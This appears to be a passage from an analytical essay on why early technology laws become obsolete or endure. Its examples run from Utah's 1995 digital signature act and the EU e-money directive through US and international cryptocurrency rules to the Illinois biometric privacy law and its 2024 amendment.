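In most of the cases so far, an agency, a legislature or a court had to act before a rule lost its force. But a rule can also stop mattering while its text stays the same. When a technology is young, lawmakers often define what a rule covers by describing the machine or method that engineers expect to succeed. If customers choose another design for the same purpose, the rule remains valid but covers products that few people buy.

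It is hard to say when a rule became obsolete, because nobody votes on it or announces it. The best evidence is how many people use the design the rule covers. Five laws passed between 1992 and 2000 show how rules become obsolete.

### Digital signatures

In the mid-1990s many people expected strangers to make contracts over the internet, and each side would need proof of who the other was. Cryptographers had a method in which a signer has a private key and a matching public key, both very large numbers, and uses the private key to transform a document. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. A company called a certification authority ties the public key to a named person by checking the person's identity and issuing a certificate.

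The Utah Digital Signature Act of 1995 regulated certification authorities and endorsed one certificate model, X.509. It was the first comprehensive statute of its kind in the world, according to Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world*, and by 1996 another half-dozen governments and several large companies had asked the state about it. Critics objected that only a few companies owned the patents needed to use the method, according to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*.

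Hardly anyone bought the certificates. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, put the number of internet contracts that relied on them at close to zero. According to a trade report Winn cites, financial institutions had installed more than 25,000 server certificates from VeriSign, a leading supplier, since 1998, but only about 345 certificates for users.

Online shoppers paid by credit card, and shops checked the billing address and ran software to spot fraud. Companies that traded regularly signed agreements beforehand on how to identify each other and who would bear any losses. Neither group needed a third party to vouch for a digital signature. These signatures were also only as secure as the private key. If the key was on an office computer and its owner left the password in view, anyone in the office could sign.

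The same mathematics succeeded in Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. SSL requires a certificate only from the website. The browser checks it automatically, and the customer signs nothing. Utah's legislators had regulated a different use of the technology, which failed. The main exception Winn found was in the electricity industry, where federal regulators required certificates from companies reserving space on transmission lines.

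In June 2000 Congress took the opposite approach in the E-SIGN Act, which accepts almost any electronic sound or symbol as a signature if the person means to sign. "It can be pressing the number nine on my phone," an executive at a digital signature company told BizWest (2000). The Act also stopped states from giving one technology a higher legal status than others. Utah adopted its own technology-neutral law that year, and the Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) released the state from its duty to act as a certification authority.

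The old statute remained law for six more years. When a state senator planned to repeal it in late 2005, Windley (2005), in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, thought the repeal was not a bad thing because nobody was using the law. The governor signed the repeal in March 2006. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to the neutral laws of 2000 and the technology's failure to catch on in the state. Removing the unused law still took some work, because the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, as introduced, repealed 29 sections and amended 12 others, including rules on non-profit corporations and controlled drugs.

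The European Union's directive of December 1999 was more flexible. Courts could not reject a signature merely because it was electronic, but only signatures made with an approved certificate and a secure device, in practice usually a smart card, automatically counted as equal to handwritten ones. The European Commission reported in 2006 that these signatures had spread much more slowly than it had expected, while people were using simpler methods for online banking and tax returns. The EU replaced the directive with the eIDAS regulation, adopted in 2014 and applied from July 2016. It kept the general protection and the special status, but it lets a provider hold the signing key on its own servers, so a customer can sign from a phone.

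### Electronic money

In the mid-1990s, European banks were testing prepaid chip cards that they hoped would replace coins. One such card, Mondex, started in Swindon, England, in 1995. The EU's electronic money directive of September 2000 followed this model. It defined electronic money as value "stored on an electronic device", and its preamble gave a chip card and computer memory as examples. The directive required issuers to have €1 million in initial capital and let them do little other business.

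Shoppers mostly kept using cash and bank cards. Online, many preferred accounts that a company kept on its own servers, such as PayPal's. It was unclear whether the directive covered these accounts or the prepaid phone credit that people spent on ringtones. PayPal obtained a British electronic money licence in 2004, so the directive did not completely exclude such firms, but few firms applied for a full licence.

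In 2009 the EU replaced the 2000 directive with one that defines electronic money as a claim on the issuer, wherever the value is stored. The new directive also cut the initial capital requirement to €350,000 and let issuers run other businesses, so the definition was only part of the problem. High entry costs would probably have kept many firms away even if the original definition had been perfect.

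### Home recording

Digital audio tape, which Sony launched in 1987, made copies as good as the original. Record companies feared mass copying and threatened to sue the manufacturers. The Audio Home Recording Act of October 1992 settled the dispute. It required digital recorders to include a system that let people copy an original but not copy the copy, and it required makers and importers to pay royalties of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media. In return, nobody could sue over the sale of such recorders or over consumers' non-commercial copying with them.

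Few households bought the digital tape recorders that prompted the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. People copied CDs onto their computers instead, and in 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music in the MP3 format. The record industry's trade association sued, but in June 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that the Act did not cover the Rio. The Act applied to devices that copied from a "digital music recording", meaning an object that contained little except music. The Rio could copy only from a computer's hard drive, which also holds programs.

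The trial judge had pointed out that under this reading any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing the music through a computer. The appeals court accepted this and thought Congress had created the gap on purpose, since the computer industry had bargained for its machines to be left out. The Act therefore became obsolete partly because the companies whose design would later win had lobbied for an exemption years before the product that exposed the gap, while record companies and tape manufacturers were arguing over tape.

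Consumers also lost their benefit from the bargain. When record companies sued Napster, the file-sharing service argued that the Act protected its users, but in 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that the Act did not cover downloads to a hard drive. Congress has never updated the Act to cover such downloads, which fits the prediction that statutes will remain in force while new products reduce their effect.

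### A British register that never opened

Part I of the UK Parliament's *Electronic Communications Act 2000* told ministers to set up a voluntary register of approved companies offering "cryptography support services", to help the public trust them. The definition excluded anyone who only supplied software or hardware. Most people got their encryption inside a browser or another program, so the register would have missed the products they used.

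Campaigners were suspicious of the scheme because in the 1990s the government had considered key escrow, under which users of encryption leave a spare key with a third party so that the authorities can obtain it. The government dropped the idea in 1999, and the Act barred ministers from using its powers to bring it back. Parliament also added an unusual sunset clause that would repeal Part I if ministers had not brought it into force within five years.

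The UK government never started its official approval scheme for encryption services, and its power to do so lapsed on 25 May 2005. The industry had set up its own approval scheme, which made an official one less necessary. A lawyer quoted in Out-Law's *Government lets go of encryption regulation powers* (2005) suggested another reason: a separate Act could force people to hand over encrypted information or their keys, although those powers were not yet in force. The market's adoption of a different design was therefore probably not the only reason the official scheme was never started.

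Part II of the same Act, which is still in force with amendments, made electronic signatures admissible in court. It defines them as anything in electronic form that people attach to a message to show that it is genuine. Britain's unused scheme lapsed without a vote, whereas Utah needed a long bill to repeal its own. The clause would have removed a useful scheme just as easily, but only if no minister had wanted to start it within five years.

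| Rule | Adopted | Design lawmakers expected | Design that won, and its arrival | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Audio Home Recording Act | 1992 | Digital tape recorders | Computers and MP3 players, 1998 | In force, but misses most home copying |
| Utah Digital Signature Act | 1995 | Certificates for each signer | Card payments over SSL, 1995 | Repealed in 2006 |
| EU electronic signature directive | 1999 | Smart cards with certificates | Passwords and one-time codes, 1990s | Replaced by eIDAS, adopted in 2014 |
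| EU electronic money directive | 2000 | Prepaid chip cards | Bank cards and online accounts; PayPal, 1999 | Replaced in 2009 |
| UK register of cryptography services | 2000 | Separate service providers | Encryption inside browsers, 1995 | Lapsed in 2005 |

In every case but home recording, the winning design was already on sale when the law passed or arrived the same year. Lawmakers had to guess which of the available options people would like rather than foresee an invention, and the experts advising them often guessed wrong too.

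Legislatures replaced or repealed three of these laws after nine, eleven and fifteen years. That is roughly the usual pace, since about half of ordinary programmes would change within fifteen years. These cases are well known because the laws failed, so they are weak evidence of how often early rules become obsolete.

### Specific or neutral wording

The usual advice is to write technology-neutral rules, which describe what a product does, not how it works. In *Future-Proofing Law*, Chander (2017) gives the example of a trade dispute over China's promise to open its market for distributing sound recordings. China argued that it had meant only physical copies. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that the promise included electronic distribution, because its terms were general enough for their meaning to change over time.

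Lawmakers can also try to include future designs explicitly. The US children's privacy law, COPPA, defines the internet by its current protocols and "any predecessor or successor protocols". The aviation law that was applied to drones covered any aircraft "hereafter invented". Lawmakers can also let judges decide afterwards, as American courts do when they rule whether a new use of copyrighted work is fair.

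Rules that describe what a technology does can still leave gaps. California's rules for testing self-driving cars covered technology that could drive without a human controlling or monitoring it. Tesla argued that the rules did not apply to its Autopilot system because the driver had to keep watching. Chander points out that Tesla's cars fell outside the rules because they were less automated than some drivers believed. Uber made the same argument about its test cars, but the state disagreed.

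Numerical limits are even riskier. In 2017 five states legalised delivery robots on pavements after lobbying by Starship Technologies, whose robot weighed about 40 pounds. A Wisconsin legislator apparently set that state's 80-pound limit by doubling the weight of Starship's robot. A competitor's robot weighed more than 80 pounds, so the new law did not permit it. Thresholds based on the computing power used to train an AI model have a similar weakness, because they also use one feature of current products as a proxy for what lawmakers care about.

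Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, doubts that better drafting is enough. He calls a technology inchoate if it is far from fully developed. Such a technology is typically new, with many small firms working on it, no settled use and an unpredictable future. Passenger aircraft in the 1920s were less inchoate than they might seem, because people could picture an airline even if they doubted that it would be profitable. Gervais argues that the more inchoate the technology and the broader the rule, the more likely the rule is to miss its target.

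A rule can become obsolete because it pushes people towards a different design. After courts shut down Napster, which kept a central directory of files, users moved to programs with no centre to shut down. Gervais therefore thinks governments should write rules specific to a technology that is still developing only as a precaution against serious harm, and otherwise let courts and agencies decide case by case. A court ruling binds fewer people than a statute, and a higher court can correct it.

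He accepts that an early rule can do less economic damage than one that arrives after jobs and investment have grown, but he thinks the risk that it will miss its target matters more. But case-by-case decisions can be slow, as the ten-year fight over the Child Online Protection Act showed, and entrenchment continues in the meantime.

Neutral wording also leaves the people who must obey a law less certain of what it requires, because somebody has to decide what words such as "reliable" or "reasonable" mean. Under Utah's Act, a business could know in advance which signatures would hold up, whereas under E-SIGN it knows only that a court won't reject a signature for being electronic, and it may still have to prove who signed. The technology writer Jon Udell was at first dismayed that E-SIGN gave no guidance on keys or certificates, then accepted the case for leaving it out. "I keep flip-flopping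 on the issue," he wrote in *Utah's PKI experiment* (Udell, 2002).

Broad words can also cover things nobody meant to regulate, as the Locomotives Act of 1865 did with cars. Narrow rules tend to become obsolete, while the effect of broad ones tends to depend on who interprets them. In the United States that is now more often a judge, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

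The American rules on bank transfers show that a technology-neutral standard can last. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, drafted in 1989 and adopted by every state, makes it hard for a customer to disown a payment order if the bank followed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure that the two had agreed on. Winn notes that the result depends on that agreement and on how well the technology suits the transaction. The standard has outlasted several generations of banking technology, but banks learn exactly what it requires from court rulings. In 2009 thieves used a building company's password to make nearly $590,000 in withdrawals from its account at a Maine bank, and in 2012 a federal appeals court held that the bank's online security had not been commercially reasonable.

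## Cryptocurrency rules rescinded or replaced after the industry grew

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, started in January 2009. It lets people send value to each other through a shared public record that no bank or government controls, so it did not fit well into laws about banks, money and investments. Governments mostly extended those laws to cover it. In March 2013 the US Treasury told businesses that exchanged Bitcoin for dollars to follow the anti-money-laundering rules for money transmitters, and a year later the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided to tax it as property. In December 2013 China barred its banks from handling Bitcoin.

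People were trading Bitcoin before any of these rules were written, so none is strictly pre-commercial. But most early buyers were enthusiasts. A reasonable date for commercial arrival is 2017, when the price rose from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000 and millions of people opened accounts. China's bank ban and New York's 2015 licence requirement were adopted before then and still apply. Most of the rules that governments have since cancelled were adopted later.

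### New York's BitLicense

Benjamin Lawsky, New York's superintendent of financial services, proposed the BitLicense in July 2014, five months after the collapse of Mt. Gox, then the best-known Bitcoin exchange. It took effect on 24 June 2015 and was the first comprehensive state framework for cryptocurrency businesses, according to the payments company Spark. Anyone who stored, exchanged, transmitted or issued virtual currency for New Yorkers needed either the licence or a state banking charter with his department's approval, but shops that accepted Bitcoin and people who only wrote software were exempt. Existing firms had 45 days to apply, according to the law firm Katten's *New York BitLicense Regulations Virtually Certain to Significantly Impact Transactions*.

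A licensed firm had to hold as much capital as the superintendent thought necessary, keep all of its customers' coins, run programmes against money laundering and hacking, and submit to an examination at least every two years. It also needed permission before launching a materially new product.

At least ten firms stopped serving New York within weeks, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex. The department approved Circle, a payments company, that September, but had licensed or chartered only about 25 companies by the rule's fifth anniversary. Coinbase and PayPal now hold licences, and Gemini and Paxos hold trust charters.

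Uber and Lyft also left Austin over a rule they disliked, and a year later they won a state law that overrode it. The firms that left New York had no equally convenient authority to appeal to, because the BitLicense was already a state rule that only the state itself, Congress or the courts could remove.

The department has both loosened and tightened the rule. In 2020 it began offering conditional licences, which let a newcomer operate in partnership with a licensed firm, and PayPal was the first to use one. In April 2023 it started charging licensed firms for the cost of their supervision (Cabral, Weed and Castañeda, 2023, *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity*). The department also still applies the rule to large companies. In January 2023 Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million fine and spend another $50 million on compliance, and the next month the department ordered Paxos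 to stop issuing a dollar-linked coin branded by Binance, the world's largest exchange. The BitLicense was still in force in June 2026, according to the news site CryptoSlate.

Firms that had paid to comply probably had a reason to keep the rule, as the theory of sunk investment suggests. Scandal probably did at least as much to preserve it. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. New York had never licensed its American arm, so New Yorkers could not open accounts there. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill for a similar licence that September. He signed one in October 2023, and after a one-year postponement the licence became compulsory in July 2026. New York's approval did not guarantee safety. Gemini, which had a New York charter, ran a lending programme that froze about $1 billion of customers' assets the month FTX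 failed.

About three in five federal programmes last eleven years without substantial change, so the BitLicense's age alone is unremarkable. But the cryptocurrency industry had the money and motive to get rid of it, and used both more successfully in Washington.

### An old law and a new president

Congress wrote no law specifically for cryptocurrency trading, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, relied on statutes from 1933 and 1934. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, a scheme counts as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. In 2017 the SEC concluded that some crypto tokens met the test, which meant that their issuers usually had to register them and publish accounts, and that exchanges listing them had to register too.

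Few companies registered. The SEC sued Ripple, the company behind the token XRP, in 2020, and Coinbase and Binance in 2023. A federal judge held in July 2023 that Ripple had broken the law when it sold tokens to institutions, but not when it sold them on exchanges, where buyers could not know who was selling.

The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the one against Binance in May. Its current chairman, Paul Atkins, used to advise the industry, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Neither the wording of the securities laws nor the 1946 test had changed. The result is close to officials no longer enforcing a rule, although a different chairman could bring such cases again.

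The SEC also withdrew Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 121 (SAB 121), accounting guidance it had written for the crypto industry. Under the bulletin, which took effect in April 2022, companies that safeguarded other people's crypto were to record a liability equal to the coins' market value, and a matching asset, on their own balance sheets. They also had to disclose what kinds of coins they held and any concentration of risk, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Rescinds Crypto Asset Accounting Guidance* (2025).

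The two entries cancel out for an ordinary company, but they matter to a bank. If a bank takes custody of $10 billion in Bitcoin for its customers, its total assets on paper grow by $10 billion. If regulators require capital equal to 5% of total assets, the bank needs another $500 million for a service that might earn it a small fee. Banks complained that this kept them out of the business, and in 2024 the SEC's staff began to accept arrangements, including one at BNY, that avoided the requirement.

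According to CryptoSlate's *SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 121*, Congress tried to end the bulletin first. In October 2023 the government's audit office decided that the bulletin counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority in both chambers. In May 2024 the House voted 228–182 to cancel it, and the Senate voted 60–38. President Biden vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

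The SEC's staff rescinded the bulletin themselves on 23 January 2025, three days after Trump took office. In the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 122* (2025), they told custodians to use the general accounting standard for possible losses, which normally requires a company to record a liability only if a loss is probable and the company can estimate the amount. Custodians still have to tell investors about significant risks.

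SAB 121 lasted less than three years. At the base rate, only about one rule in eight would have changed that soon. The bulletin was also about as easy to remove as a federal rule can be, because staff had issued it without public comment or a vote by the commissioners and could withdraw it the same way.

### A tax rule that never took effect

Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn an IRS rule on decentralised exchanges, where people trade directly with each other through software and no company holds their coins. The rule treated anyone who ran a website or app that gave people access to the software as a broker, who would have to report customers' names, addresses and sale proceeds to the IRS. The IRS wrote the rule under a 2021 law on tax reporting by brokers and published it on 30 December 2024, to apply to sales from January 2027.

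Congress cancelled the IRS's DeFi broker reporting rule with *Public Law 119-5* (2025), which Trump signed on 10 April, 101 days after the rule was published. The IRS removed the rule in July, according to Orrick's *Treasury revokes final rule following Congress's repeal* (2025). Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Demise of DeFi Broker Reporting* reports that Congress's tax staff expected the repeal to add $3.9 billion to the deficit. The IRS cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

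The IRS had issued its rule for centralised brokers, such as Coinbase, in July 2024. That rule survived because the deadline for cancelling it had passed by the time the new Congress met. The two rules came from the same agency under the same statute, less than six months apart. The decentralised exchanges had a better argument against their rule, since many hold no information about their users. But a rule that an outgoing administration finishes in its last weeks is vulnerable to cancellation regardless of its quality or the size of the industry.

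### The stablecoin law

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The largest, Tether, dates from 2014. Issuers in the United States worked under state money transmitter laws that had been written for businesses such as wire services. Paul Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins* calls these laws a patchwork.

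The GENIUS Act of July 2025 replaced much of this with a national system. The House passed it 308 to 122 and the Senate 68 to 30, according to Paul Hastings' *The GENIUS Act*. Issuers with less than $10 billion outstanding may choose a state regulator if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones, and larger issuers come under federal supervision.

The industry wanted the GENIUS Act (*119th Congress Public Law 27*), which made stablecoins clearly legal and established that they are neither securities nor commodities. The Act overrides state licensing requirements for approved issuers but leaves state consumer protection law in place. New York's licence therefore loses some of its reach over stablecoins but still covers exchanges and custodians.

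The main requirements are not yet in force. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued its detailed rules in October 2026, and they take effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Rules on money laundering will come separately. Exchanges have until July 2028 to stop selling stablecoins from unapproved issuers.

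### The market-structure bill

Companies have had less success with the bill they want most, the Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act. It would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency that would get the larger share. Developers could certify that a blockchain, the shared record behind a token, was "mature", which would move oversight of the token from the SEC to the CFTC, according to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. Exchanges would have to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own.

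Critics told NPR that giving most of the power to the CFTC was a way to avoid scrutiny, which industry executives denied. Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase called it "an abomination" that tens of millions of Americans were investing without clear oversight. He has a point, but Coinbase also has a reason to want a statute now. The SEC went from hostile to friendly after one presidential election and could turn hostile again after the next, and an Act of Congress is much harder to undo than a staff bulletin.

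The House passed its version in July 2025. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support for a Senate draft, partly over limits on the rewards that exchanges pay to customers who hold stablecoins. Banks wanted those limits because they feared losing deposits. For a while the main conflict was between an older industry and a newer one, as it had been with taxis. Banks, however, have far more lobbyists than taxi companies.

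On 15 September 2026 a Senate motion to begin debate on the CLARITY Act failed by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). Many Democrats had asked for limits on officials' crypto businesses, with the president's own in mind. Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026) reported that the White House had not answered a bipartisan proposal from July that would have banned federal elected officials and judges from issuing tokens and required them to sell related interests or put them in a blind trust. The president's support had brought the industry friendly regulators, but his business interests contributed to the bill's defeat.

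The CLARITY Act dies if it does not pass by 3 January 2027. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thought passage unlikely in mid-November because Democrats had just won both chambers. House Democrats were already discussing a broader bill that would build on investor protections Representative Maxine Waters had proposed.

### What the campaign money bought

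The industry's super PACs, which may spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $130 million on the 2024 federal elections and $170.5 million on the 2026 elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $125.5 million of the 2026 money went to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats.

Fairshake, the largest network, claimed a win rate of 91% in 2024 and 92% in 2026. These figures are weak evidence of its influence, because it gives small sums to many candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Coin flips would produce 10 or more wins in 18 races about two times in five. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, roughly half of it on candidates who lost.

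The Ohio Senate races come closest to a repeated test of the effect of the industry's money. In 2024 the industry spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a leading critic of crypto who chaired the Senate's banking committee. He lost, and Fairshake said this was "thanks to our efforts". But Trump won Ohio by eleven points, and Brown ran well ahead of his party. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, and he won. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, notes that the industry also lost Bryan Steil, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. But Democrats did well generally that year, so neither Ohio race isolates the effect of the money.

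Campaign spending may influence senators through fear even when it doesn't change an election result. A senator who has seen $10 million spent against a colleague may vote differently. The votes in Congress are consistent with this but don't establish it. The Senate voted 60–38 against SAB 121 in May 2024, before that year's general election but after Fairshake had spent about $10 million against one Senate candidate in California's March primary. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act the next year. But no Democrat later voted to take up the CLARITY Act, even though Fairshake was better funded than ever and an election was seven weeks away.

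Trump's victory helped the industry more than any congressional race did, because the SEC's reversal required only new people at the agency. Crypto donors also backed him, but voters had many other reasons to choose him.

### India, China and the European Union

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, ordered banks in April 2018 to stop serving crypto businesses within three months. Several exchanges closed. India's Supreme Court struck down the order in March 2020. The court accepted that the central bank could act before any harm occurred, but found the order disproportionate because the bank had not shown that dealing with exchanges had harmed any institution it regulated. American judges had asked for similar evidence in cases about the internet speech laws. This standard is difficult for an early rule to meet, since the harm it is meant to prevent may not have happened yet.

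The order had lasted 23 months. India's government then turned to taxes, which courts are more reluctant to overturn. Since 2022 it has taxed crypto gains at 30%, without letting traders deduct losses on other coins, and withheld 1% of the value of most sales. Much of the trading moved to foreign exchanges.

China, by contrast, kept tightening its rules. It closed its domestic exchanges in 2017, and in 2021 it suppressed Bitcoin mining, the energy-intensive computing that secures Bitcoin's transaction record, and declared all crypto business illegal. In February 2026 the central bank and seven other agencies kept the ban and extended it to unapproved yuan-linked stablecoins issued abroad. Several of the world's largest exchanges had started in China but moved away, so the firms with the most reason to fight the ban were no longer there. Hong Kong has since licensed exchanges under its own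 law. The ban has been imperfect. The University of Cambridge estimates that China's share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero in mid-2021 but was back to about a fifth by the start of 2022.

In 2023 the European Union adopted Markets in Crypto-Assets (MiCA), a single regulation that replaced national rules. Since 2020 EU law had required exchanges and custodians to register and check for money laundering, and a few countries, including France and Germany, had added their own licences. MiCA's stablecoin rules began to apply in June 2024 and the rest that December. Firms already operating under national law could continue until 1 July 2026 at the latest, though some countries set earlier dates. Tether did not seek authorisation, and exchanges stopped offering its coin to European customers.

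| Rule | Adopted | Commercial arrival | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's ban on banks handling Bitcoin | 2013 | 2017, first mass boom | Kept, within a much wider ban |
| New York's BitLicense | 2015 | 2017 | In force; fees added in 2023 |
| India's ban on banks serving crypto firms | 2018 | 2017 | Struck down in 2020 |
| SAB 121 | 2022 | 2017 | Rescinded in 2025 |
| EU's MiCA | 2023 | 2017 | In force; transition over |
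| US tax reporting for decentralised exchanges | 2024 | 2020, first boom in such exchanges | Cancelled in 2025 before it applied |
| GENIUS Act | 2025 | 2017 | Main rules bind from January 2027 |

### Were the replacements weaker?

When a broader statute replaces a rule, firms usually accept new duties in return for legal certainty, as ride-hailing companies did under state laws. An established industry may also gain something, as banks did when they got a ban on stablecoin issuers paying interest.

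Compared with the rules that officials were actually applying to most firms, the new statutes require more:

- In the United States only an approved company may issue a payment stablecoin. Anyone who knowingly breaks this rule faces up to five years in prison.
- Issuers must hold at least a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins.
- They must publish their reserves monthly and have accountants examine the report. The chief executive and finance chief must certify it, with criminal penalties for certifying what they know to be false.
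- They must be able to freeze coins when the authorities lawfully order it, and coin holders come first if an issuer goes bankrupt.
- In the EU, exchanges and custodians need authorisation and minimum capital, custodians are liable for coins they lose through their own failures, and insider dealing in crypto is illegal.

In June 2022, New York had already told the stablecoin issuers it supervised to hold full reserves and have accountants check them monthly. The GENIUS Act in effect applied a version of this strict state approach nationally, whereas Texas overrode Austin's stricter rules.

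The Act also has weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) notes that the Act exempts issuers from bank capital standards, treats an application as approved if regulators do not act within 120 days, and bars issuers, but not exchanges, from paying interest.

The comparison changes if the old rule is the SEC's reading of securities law. That reading would have required most token issuers to publish accounts as listed companies do, and exchanges to register or close. Compared with that, the CLARITY Act would be much looser, and the present arrangement, with neither that enforcement nor a new statute, is looser still. But the SEC never got most of the industry to comply, and the courts had only partly agreed with it, so investors may not have lost much protection in practice.

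Decentralised exchanges remain the main gap in the rules. Congress cancelled the tax rule for them, MiCA leaves out fully decentralised services, and the CLARITY Act would exempt some of these exchanges from registration. Michael Kaercher of New York University's Tax Law Center has suggested the tax repeal will encourage companies to build more decentralised products. If customers switch to them, the reporting duties that still apply to Coinbase and its rivals will cover a shrinking share of trades, just as the law on home recording covered a shrinking share of copying once people began copying music on computers.

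## Restrictions that lasted for decades

New York's BitLicense and China's ban on banks handling Bitcoin have both outlasted a boom, but neither is much more than a decade old. Three older restrictions are better evidence that early rules don't always give way. Illinois has required companies to get consent before scanning people's faces or fingerprints since 2008. Britain has limited research on human embryos to their first 14 days since 1990, and the United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land since 1973. For much of that time, however, hardly anyone was both able and eager to break the embryo and supersonic rules.

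### The Illinois biometric law

In the mid-2000s, companies were testing fingerprint payments in Illinois grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. One of them, Pay By Touch, went bankrupt, leaving it unclear who would end up with its customers' fingerprints. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, led a campaign for a law, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2008, according to the group's *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*. Legislators knew they were acting early, as the findings at the start of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) state that the full ramifications of the technology "are not fully known". According to the findings, they didn't wait because a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

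The Act, known as BIPA, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell the data, and it must publish a schedule for destroying them within three years of its last contact with the person. The Act exempts government bodies, their contractors and most financial institutions, so some of the most likely opponents had no reason to fight it.

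Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. The Act sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater, and the loser pays the winner's legal fees. Few people lose a provable sum of money when an employer stores their fingerprint without asking, so without fixed damages lawyers would take hardly any of these cases.

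Fingerprint scanning was already being tested in 2008, but few businesses used face recognition. Facebook brought it to a mass market in 2010 and 2011, when it began suggesting names for people in users' photos. Lawyers paid little attention to BIPA until 2015, when Illinois users sued Facebook for building templates of their faces without consent. Facebook argued that the Act excluded photographs and therefore anything derived from them, but the judge disagreed. The legislators had listed scans of "face geometry" without describing a particular machine, and that wording covered later products.

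A lawsuit against the theme park company Six Flags opened the courts to many more claims. Six Flags had taken the thumbprint of Stacy Rosenbach's teenage son for a season pass, and she sued although nobody had stolen or misused the print. An appeals court had distinguished "technical" violations from actual harm. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected that distinction, holding that people who sue "need not allege some actual injury or adverse effect", according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Supreme Court Decides Actual Harm Not Required to Bring Claim*. The law firm Reed Smith (2019) predicted that companies would now press the legislature to limit the right to sue.

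A year later Facebook agreed to pay $550 million. The judge thought this too little, and the company raised its offer to $650 million, which he approved in February 2021. About 1.6 million people claimed shares of at least $345 each, and their lawyers received $97.5 million. That November, partly because of the state law, Facebook shut down its face recognition system worldwide and said it would delete the templates of more than a billion people.

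### What the 2024 amendment took away

Most BIPA cases are about employees who clock in with a fingerprint. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided, by four votes to three, that White Castle had committed a separate violation every time an employee scanned a finger. People can sue over the previous five years, in which a worker who clocks in and out 250 days a year makes 2,500 scans. At the lower damages rate of $1,000 per violation, that comes to $2.5 million. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers, and warned of "annihilative liability", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*. The court acknowledged the problem and suggested that the legislature look at it.

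The legislature did so within eighteen months. Since August 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as a single violation with one recovery. The same worker can now claim $1,000 for the missing consent, or $5,000 if the employer was reckless. The amendment also let companies collect the written release electronically.

The amendment left unclear whether the new limit applied to lawsuits already filed. Several trial judges decided it did not, but on 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed them in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* According to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois' Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026), the court considered the change procedural, and the decision could be worth millions or even billions of dollars to companies. State courts have final authority over Illinois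 law, so the ruling binds only federal judges.

By the definitions used here, BIPA has both survived and weakened. Companies must still get consent before scanning anyone, as in 2008, and people can still sue without proving harm, but the penalties are far smaller for the largest group of defendants. This is roughly what one would expect, since companies had little reason to spend money fighting a requirement they could meet with a form and a signature, and more reason to fight damages that could bankrupt them.

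At the base rate, about half of federal programmes would last sixteen years without substantial change, so the Act's age is unremarkable. It is more striking that the consent rule survived intact through a decade of litigation against some of the world's richest companies.

### Private lawsuits as a source of durability

Most of the rules that officials stopped applying depended on one agency for enforcement. The SEC could drop its case against Coinbase after an election without any change to securities law. Nobody can end enforcement that way in Illinois, because thousands of people can each sue, and ending their right to do so requires a new statute.

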